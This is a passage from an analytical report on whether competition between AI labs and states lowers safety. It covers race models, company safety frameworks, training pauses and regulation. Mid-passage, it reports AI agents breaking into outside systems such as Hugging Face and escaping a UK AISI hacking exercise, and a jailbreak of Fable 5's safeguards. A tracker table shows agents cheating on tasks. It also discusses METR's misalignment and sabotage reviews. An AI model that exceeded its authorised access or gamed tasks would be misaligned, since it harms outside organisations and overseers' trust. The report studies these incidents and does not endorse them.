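*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, each of two states chooses to race or to pause. Pausing slows a state down, but if it still wins, its AI is safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory has a value of 1, and the harm from a catastrophe is measured relative to that.

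For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little luck involved, the formulas give two thresholds for the harm from a catastrophe, about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if the harm is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above 8.9. In between, each state does what it expects its rival to do. The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser still gets 30% of the prize.

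Judging by these numbers, any government that took human extinction seriously would pause. In practice, though, the decision depends on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see it as worse, and cite experts' warnings in 2023, the first global AI safety summit that November and the safety institutes that followed. They do not weigh this against later moves in the opposite direction, such as the Trump administration's decision to drop President Biden's AI order. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

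The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe, so holding back achieves nothing. Roussel and colleagues assume that holding back reduces the risk for everyone, because the state that pauses may still win. Armstrong and colleagues' model is closer to Roussel and colleagues' model. In it, enmity measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so a worse disaster means lower enmity and more safety.

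Tan's assumption fits a race that is already under way, with a rival who will not stop. Tan recognises this and contrasts the result with a RAND Corporation model in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, which could also be countries, that can react to each other. Each firm keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. Every advance at the frontier risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe. A firm that stops reduces the risk only if its rival notices and stops too.

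If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress would not be worth the risk even if its rival stood still. If they find out slowly, there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain, although the firms could still settle on one where both stop. If each strongly doubts that the other is rational enough to stop, disaster is certain in every equilibrium. Faster detection can make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

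Tan's pessimism is therefore most convincing where rivals cannot observe or trust each other. Some evidence suggests that developers would prefer to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour pausing if all their competitors did. But such statements are easy to make, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

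### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of an American push for AGI often argue that a country with a large lead can slow down to make its systems safe. Armstrong and colleagues' formula seems to support this, since safety rises with the size of the lead until safety is complete.

Jensen and colleagues find that an advantage for one developer can raise or lower safety, depending on its size. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If computing power keeps getting cheaper for one developer, its rivals eventually cannot compete, and the chance of avoiding disaster approaches 100%. But a small discount can reduce safety when more powerful systems are harder to make safe. Even helping a developer that is somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can reduce safety. A lead of a few months, which competitors can shorten by copying,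 seems closer to a small discount than a large one.

A lead can also discourage the country that is behind from pausing. Suppose the loss from a catastrophe is 2 in the model of Roussel and colleagues. Two equally capable states could then both pause, and neither would want to start racing. If one of them had a lead of 0.2, it would pause even against a racing rival, but the rival would race even if the leader paused, because racing would be its only good chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe would then be about 6%, compared with 15% when both race and zero when both pause.

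The formulas also take the lead as given, but the policy is to pursue one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, object that pursuing a lead makes the rival hurry too. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. But they find that certainty implausible and argue that a country can influence whether its opponent races.

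In the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5 give the leader a safety level of 0.6. If a national programme raises the lead to 0.5 and enmity stays the same, the leader can be completely safe. But if the programme alarms the rival and enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.5, which is lower than before the programme. A bigger lead raises safety only if it grows proportionally more than enmity does.

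There is little evidence on how China would respond. The Chinese conference participant who said that American talk of dominance had made it harder to argue for guardrails supports the objection, but that is one person's account. Supporters of racing also argue, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain, that researchers may need to study powerful AI systems before they can learn to control them, and that such systems could eventually do some of the research themselves. If so, developing AI more slowly would also delay safety research.

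A country's lead also differs from a company's. The United States could be well ahead of China while its two best companies were almost level. The formula would then predict very little safety from the leading company, however far behind the Chinese were. A national lead would provide extra time for safety only if the government could stop American companies from using that time to race one another.

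### What the models cannot show about real states

Nobody has measured enmity between the United States and China, how strongly either government wants to avoid a catastrophe, or how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions. So the models can show how rivalry could lower safety and what the result would depend on, but not how much rivalry has lowered it. In most of the models, the players also want a single decisive prize, and it is unclear whether China's government is pursuing one.

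Most of the models also assume that safety slows development. Jensen and colleagues allow for the opposite, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe. Where customers care this much about safety, competition could raise standards.

Real governments do not make decisions as a single person would. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American policy results from many people's decisions, and that a party trying to win the next election may act against the country's long-term interest. None of these models includes a rule-maker such as the EU.

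The models are also a poor guide to user rights. In most of them, the winner takes precautions only because a disaster would hurt it too. A company that misuses personal data may harm only its users, so it may lack that reason for restraint.

Finally, the theorists build rivalry into their models and leave out most other reasons for lowering a standard, so the models cannot show whether a real government weakened a rule because of a foreign competitor or because its own companies asked it to.

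## Safety practice in AI companies under competition

Theory does not settle whether developers lower their standards because of rivals, but there is some direct evidence from AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy on which dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and which protections it needs before it trains or releases a model. All three companies state in their frameworks that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. Evidence that any of them has cut safety work because of a foreign competitor is much weaker, and several American and Chinese companies became more cautious in the second half of 2026.

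### Competitor clauses in the safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* commits the company not to release a model whose dangerous abilities reach a "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it requires safeguards even during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, says OpenAI "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the basis of its approach.

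Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published on 17 April, Google DeepMind may consider the capabilities and protections of other public models when it decides whether a model that people could misuse is safe enough to release. It reasons that if equally capable models have few protections, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company may also accept its security against theft as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, reports that the same update raised Google's security standard for misuse risks, but finds little external accountability.

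This reasoning can be sound for one company, because if a dangerous ability is already freely available, another unprotected model adds little danger. But when several developers reason this way, each can cite the others' weak protections to justify its own. Chinese open-weight models are public, so Google could cite a capable one with few protections to justify weakening its own. Foreign competition could directly lower American standards in this way, although the clause alone is not evidence that Google has ever used it.

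Anthropic made the largest change. In September 2023 it committed to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment with plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the current version, attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid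 slowing development*.

Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". It relaxed its commitment because of what rivals might do, which the definition of a race to the bottom allows for. It is less certain how much Anthropic relaxed the commitment, because commenters in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, disagree about whether the old policy ever promised that the company would pause even if rivals did not.

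An appendix to the new policy lists commitments for three situations. The first two involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost or that have dramatically accelerated AI progress by automating research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
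| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The second resembles the case in which governments A and B each keep their own rule as long as they trust the other to do the same. The third could raise standards. But the appendix contains no commitment to delay if several companies are close together and one is careless, the case race theorists worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too.

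Anthropic also made it harder to use rivals as an undisclosed excuse. If industry-wide risk is high and the company justifies going ahead mainly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. It also needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

### Testing and outside review

There is little public evidence on whether companies have shortened their safety tests. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports that OpenAI was relying more on automated tests to speed up product development, though people still did some of the testing. This is consistent with competitive pressure, but it does not show whether a particular rival prompted the change, and automated tests are not necessarily worse.

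Anthropic has loosened some requirements for reasons unrelated to competitors, according to its record of changes. In October 2024 it began allowing a model to receive six months' worth of further training before another full assessment, up from three. It said the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it decided that its security standard for certain models need not protect against sophisticated insiders, reasoning that the few employees able to steal a model did not much affect the risk. Companies may leave commercial motives out of such explanations.

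Some safety lapses are probably mistakes. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers, or automated filters, that help prevent people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). That account does not link the oversight to competition, though haste can cause oversights.

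Outside review has grown while competition has intensified. In October 2025 METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by two Claude models was low. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

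Even with more review, reviewers may not be satisfied. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

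The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If limited ability keeps the risk low, the risk could rise with each new model even if Anthropic keeps all its precautions. However, the review has no earlier baseline and no comparison with other companies, so it cannot show whether competition weakened those precautions.

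In November, METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Training pauses and delayed releases

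Holding back an AI model is the most costly precaution, and the simplest models of an AI race predict that no company will do it alone. In the summer of 2026, two companies did so after their AI agents attacked outside systems.

During an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 caused similar problems in a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with internet access on and the model's usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

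The company also found four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during tests built by one of its partners. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

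Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. OpenAI also added monitoring that alerts staff to worrying activity within 30 minutes and stops the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test, and the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of one-off decisions.

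On 30 November Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the decision this time. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and limited its own use of one model. More than 100 technical employees are moving from building models to safety and security.

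The six-week delay is modest, but not trivial in a close contest. If the best open-weight models remain about four months behind the best closed ones, as Epoch AI estimated for 2026, six weeks is roughly a third of that lead. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, while Amodei recommends that legislators require 60 days or more.

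*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This one-day rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because there had also been rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption. AI stocks had also fallen in September, when the heads of several companies called for slower development.

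Even with the pauses, some staff doubt that their companies are safe. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of both companies no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The report is evidence of employees' opinions and does not measure risk. It suggests that companies can hold back releases while continuing to develop more dangerous models. Anthropic itself said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

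### When companies compete on safety

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom "very real", but argues that a leading company can counteract it by setting an example. The example spreads mainly through recruitment. Amodei asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

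This is an interested party's account, and the essay gives no count of the practices that spread this way. Amodei also acknowledges that although a company has more influence when it leads, leading speeds up the whole field. Some safety researchers who have broken with Anthropic say that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, sees competition over safety emerging in China too. In Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, the starting point is low. An analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which Thorbecke uses as a baseline for Chinese developers, found a published safety report for only 3.6% of them, or about 31. The column then lists recent steps by five companies:

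| Company | Step |
|---|---|
| **Tencent** | Published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, with independent tests of severe risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company |
| **DeepSeek** | Commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control |
| **Moonshot** | Reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| **Zhipu** | Reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages |
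| **Alibaba** | Added protections to its latest flagship model and kept the more powerful version closed |

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company giving up performance for safety. The precaution matters particularly for open-weight models, because users can run them without the developer's filters.

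The sacrifice was limited, however, because the model Moonshot released was still far better at hacking than its previous one, which had scored 33%. Probably few customers choose a model for its skill at cyberattacks, so the case is also weak evidence of whether Moonshot would give up an ability that attracts customers.

Thorbecke attributes the change partly to the debate abroad and partly to Beijing. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, and a government safety framework published in September 2026 added loss of human control to its list of risks. If officials are the main reason, Chinese companies may be preparing for regulation more than competing for customers. Thorbecke's examples are recent and come from an opinion column, so they show that Chinese practice is changing direction but not that it has caught up with American practice.

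### Differences between companies and between countries

If national competition largely determined safety, models from the same country should behave fairly similarly. Gray Swan, an American security company, published results in December 2026 that show very large differences among American models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) records how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios:

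| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

The best and worst results both come from American models. Google's two models differ by 55 percentage points, more than OpenAI's model differs from xAI's. Pressure from China cannot explain this spread, because all four companies face it. These five results cannot show whether Chinese models cheat more on average, but a national difference would have to be very large to match the gap between the best and worst American models. Cheating is only one kind of unsafe behaviour, and a high rate may come from a flawed training method rather than a decision to spend less on safety.

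The American and British government tests of Kimi K3 compare Chinese and American models, but they measured how well the models could hack. Kimi K3's low score means that it was less capable of hacking than top American models, and so less dangerous in that respect, but not that Moonshot was more careful. The British test of Claude Mythos 5 was also designed to measure hacking ability, and it revealed misconduct only because the model left the exercise. The usual safeguards were off, so the test could not show how well they would have protected the public.

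These comparisons include almost no European companies. All four companies in METR's early 2026 exercise were American, so its findings do not extend to Chinese developers or to Mistral, the best-known French developer.

### Which rivals matter

Anthropic's February 2026 policy is the strongest candidate for an example of a race to the bottom. The company made a firm commitment conditional and cited its competitors as the reason. But Anthropic's appendix and the OpenAI and Google clauses do not distinguish foreign competitors from American ones.

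The companies' actions since then suggest that they mostly watch each other. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former Treasury official at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a prisoner's dilemma in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin extends the point to Google and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock-market listings, at valuations above a trillion dollars, also gave both companies a reason not to slow down, even without a Chinese competitor.

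Foreign rivalry appears more clearly in the argument against stopping AI development completely. Amodei rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On this view, China limits how long American companies could safely pause, while competition with each other influences how fast they work in the meantime. The argument about China would matter much more for a year-long pause than for a six-week one.

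There is also little sign that rivals abroad have responded by becoming less cautious themselves. Chinese developers' recent steps were towards more caution. Among American companies, OpenAI announced its exception ten months before Anthropic changed its policy, and Google published its current framework two months after that. This order is consistent with imitation, but the dates alone do not show that one company was responding to another.

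The evidence therefore fits a domestic commercial race better than an international one. It shows more clearly that companies have weakened their safety promises than that they have weakened their safety practices. Less competition from China would probably make a long pause easier to defend, but American companies would still have a reason not to slow down because they compete with one another.

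## Whether governments weaken their AI laws to keep up

A law could stop American AI companies from undercutting one another on safety, because it would bind all of them. But governments may avoid such laws, or weaken existing ones, for fear of helping a foreign rival. Since 2025, the US federal government has dropped its main safety rules and then restored part of them in voluntary form, the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's central requirements, and China has added binding rules. American and European officials cited competition when they loosened their rules, but lobbying and compliance costs also put pressure on them to do so. There is little evidence that China loosened its own rules in response.

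### How regulatory competition works

Regulatory competition starts when a government has a rule that slows companies down or raises their costs. Companies invest in countries with laxer rules, or threaten to. The government fears losing jobs and tax revenue or, with AI, economic and military power, so it relaxes the rule. Other governments then fear losing investment to that country and relax their own rules, which puts the first government under pressure again.

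This process can break down at several points. If a rule costs a company €10 million a year and moving abroad would cost it €15 million a year, its threat to leave is not credible. Moving may also fail to free the company from the rule. A manufacturer can escape a country's labour law by moving its factory, but an AI developer that moves to Texas must still comply with the EU's AI Act if it sells AI systems in the EU. To avoid the Act, it would have to give up its European customers.

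Competition can also keep governments from raising standards, even when it doesn't lower them. Porter (1999), in *Trade competition and pollution standards*, argues that pollution standards may be "stuck at the bottom" when no country dares to raise them first. *Stuck In the Mud?* (1997), a paper for an OECD study, suggests that global competition slows improvement in environmental policy. Other researchers call this regulatory chill.

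### Evidence from labour and environmental standards

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested whether countries weaken union rights when their export competitors do. They used one dataset of 137 countries from 1985 to 2002 and another of 144 countries from 1994 to 2010. Both record how far workers can organise and bargain in practice, whatever the law says. In simplified form, the model is:

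a country's standard = β × (its competitors' standards a year earlier) + other factors

The model gives more weight to competitors that export similar products in large volumes. Because a race to the bottom involves falling standards, the main test includes only countries whose competitors' standards had just fallen overall. If those countries then lowered their own standards in response, β would be clearly positive. The estimates were 0.004 and 0.001 with the first dataset and −0.025 and −0.049 with the second, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

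Earlier studies had found a race to the bottom, but they did not separate the effect of falling standards from that of rising ones. Some also identified competitors poorly. One measured export similarity with only ten product categories, so a country selling wood products could count as a close competitor of one selling steel. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for regulatory chill, in which fear of competitors holds standards down. If this were happening, countries should improve their standards once their competitors do, but the study found no such pattern.

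Their result covers only competition for export markets. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, studied competition for foreign investment among 148 developing countries over 18 years and found that cuts in other countries' labour standards lowered a country's own. The effect was clearer in enforcement than in the laws themselves, and strongest where standards were already low. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi criticise how the study measured competition, but did not test competition for investment themselves.

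Frankel (2003) surveyed the statistical research in *The Environment and Globalization* and found little evidence that openness to trade undermines national environmental regulation on average. A model by Im and McLaren, in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, suggests one reason why. In the model, globalisation makes countries richer, and richer countries want better labour standards, so every country ends up with stricter standards than it would have without trade. Standards can still worsen as more countries join the world economy.

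These studies give reason to doubt that competition automatically lowers standards. They are a weaker guide to AI, because governments competing over AI want investment as well as exports and sometimes believe that military power is at stake. An average over about 140 countries is also weak evidence of how three very large powers treat one another. The finding on enforcement is still useful, because a government can keep an AI law on the books and rarely apply it.

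### Whether deregulation buys national security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race and should deal with the risks afterward. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, rules slow developers down substantially, and getting ahead adds more security than lightly regulated AI takes away.

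On the first assumption, Abiri points out that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though American companies attracted far more private investment. Short leads weaken the case for deregulation because a country gains little by getting ahead for a few months, and a country whose rules set it back can catch up fairly quickly. The assumption could still hold if AI that improves itself gave the leader a growing advantage, and the evidence so far cannot rule this out.

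Abiri's case against the second assumption is less convincing. It relies mostly on evidence from other industries. A British scheme that let financial companies test products under supervision cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. These examples show that regulators can work faster, but not that companies would be slower without regulation. Abiri also presents a survey of institutional investors as early evidence about AI rules, although the survey was about digital assets. Abiri acknowledges that bad rules are expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

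The evidence from China is more direct. Chinese regulators delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months for a security assessment. Abiri cites this case as evidence that China regulates too, but it also shows that a rule can delay a developer by about as much as the seven months by which Chinese models trailed American ones on average. Once the paperwork was standard, most leading Chinese models passed review within weeks. The delay a safety rule causes therefore depends heavily on how well the regulator runs it.

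The third assumption matters most, because a government might accept a slower industry in exchange for safety. Abiri argues that deregulation increases the danger from cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, from biological weapons later, and eventually from AI that nobody can control. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, protects a country even when its rivals do not screen theirs. Supporters of a race reply that the country with the best AI can deter its enemies, and a lead in cyber defence could be valuable. But a government cannot work out from that argument which rules to drop. A rule against releasing a model that helps people attack power grids may slow the developer and still make the country safer.

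Abiri's title implies that rivals deregulate together, but the evidence for this is thin. The main Chinese example is Beijing's July 2023 rules on generative AI, which dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing. But regulators kept the security assessments and strict content rules, and Abiri concedes that the evidence on Beijing's motives is circumstantial.

### Fear of rivals and pressure from companies

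Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold put companies alongside governments in *AI regulation* (2025), which treats regulation as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade the rules. The government can then enforce the rules harder or tolerate the evasion, and companies can leave the market altogether. When many countries play at once, the game can end in four ways:

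| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Several local regimes** | Countries keep different rules and tolerate some evasion | Stricter consumer protection in the EU than in the United States |
| **Harmonisation** | Governments agree on common rules because the differences cost too much | Similar procedures for reviewing company mergers |
| **Brussels Effect** | Companies follow one power's strict rule everywhere | Apple's worldwide switch to USB-C chargers after an EU mandate |
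| **Fragmentation** | Countries insist on their own rules whatever the cost | China's controls on training data and foreign AI |

Lancieri and colleagues expect a fragmented world with some selective cooperation, and none of the four outcomes is in itself a race to the bottom. They stress the danger that countries will converge on weak rules because companies persuade each government separately. They call this regulatory capture, and say that the French developer Mistral has partly achieved it in the EU, as have technology companies in the United States. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about capture in American AI policy. They define capture as industry influence that produces results against the public interest.

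Regulatory capture and international rivalry can produce the same weak law. Knowing who requested a change, and whether they would have wanted it without a foreign competitor, helps distinguish the two causes, but few official documents include both facts.

### The United States

In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, whose requirements the White House called "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. In February, Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding.

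The administration and its allies also tried to override state laws directly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

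AI companies had asked for something similar in their submissions on the Action Plan. Google called for federal law to override state laws on frontier models, and OpenAI said that a "patchwork" of state rules could undermine American leadership. But companies would have had a reason to lobby even without Chinese competition, because complying with many different state laws is expensive. The Senate's near-unanimous vote also shows that the China argument did not decide the outcome.

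California and New York moved in the opposite direction, without waiting for China or the federal government. California's law of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires safety plans and incident reports. However, California's law requires less than a 2024 bill that would have made safety tests mandatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill after intense industry lobbying. His main stated objection was that it regulated models by size, not by how risky their uses were.

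The clearest sign of rivalry holding down a federal standard came in May 2026. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May under which developers could give the government early access to their most advanced models. He postponed the signing over concerns that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster also attributes the withdrawal to concerns about competitiveness. Tech Policy Press reports that the version Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release, down from up to 90 in the May draft.

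Lobbying may explain the cut just as well. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that the delay followed calls to Trump from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The White House gave another reason for limiting its role, saying that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. Both drafts were voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, so the fear of losing ground to China did not make a binding rule voluntary.

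The June order was also stricter than what had existed a month earlier. PPC Land, a news site, points out that the order closely resembles the mandatory Biden-era requirement that Trump had abolished 17 months before. His administration had removed safety reviews to stay ahead, then brought back a weaker form of them to protect national security. This supports Abiri's argument that deregulation does not reliably make a country safer.

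### The block on two Anthropic models

Kahn reports that the June 2026 block on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 began three days after their release and covered even foreign nationals inside the United States. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Fox Business reports that the department withdrew the controls on 30 June after re-examining the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

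The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If so, the block kept very little from China. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter, which it said stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests.

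According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the controls were lifted on condition that Anthropic look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments. The administration said it feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere.

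Foreign rivalry therefore raised a safety standard in this case. A government that fears a rival's use of a model has a reason to demand better safeguards and tighter security, even while it wants domestic companies to develop AI faster. This motive favours protection against hackers and spies, but gives the government no particular reason to protect users from unfair decisions.

### The European Union

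The AI Act sets duties according to risk. It bans a few practices, imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, and ensure accuracy and human oversight.

In July 2026 the EU postponed those high-risk duties through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027, so the delays are 16 months and one year respectively. The wider Omnibus package also proposed changes to data protection law.

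The European Commission gave two reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs, especially for smaller companies. Both reasons would apply without a foreign rival. But the Commission also wants the EU to become a global leader in AI, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report had linked lighter rules to Europe's ability to compete. Abiri also describes American pressure on allies to deregulate. Rivalry was therefore probably one cause among several. It is uncertain how far lighter rules would help, because European companies also face shallow capital markets and harsh bankruptcy rules. Bradford, whom Abiri cites, thinks such problems do far more than digital regulation to explain why Europe trails the United States in technology.

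The same amendment made the law stricter elsewhere by banning "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the ban took effect in December. Politicians can support such a ban without worrying much about China, since it places little burden on frontier developers.

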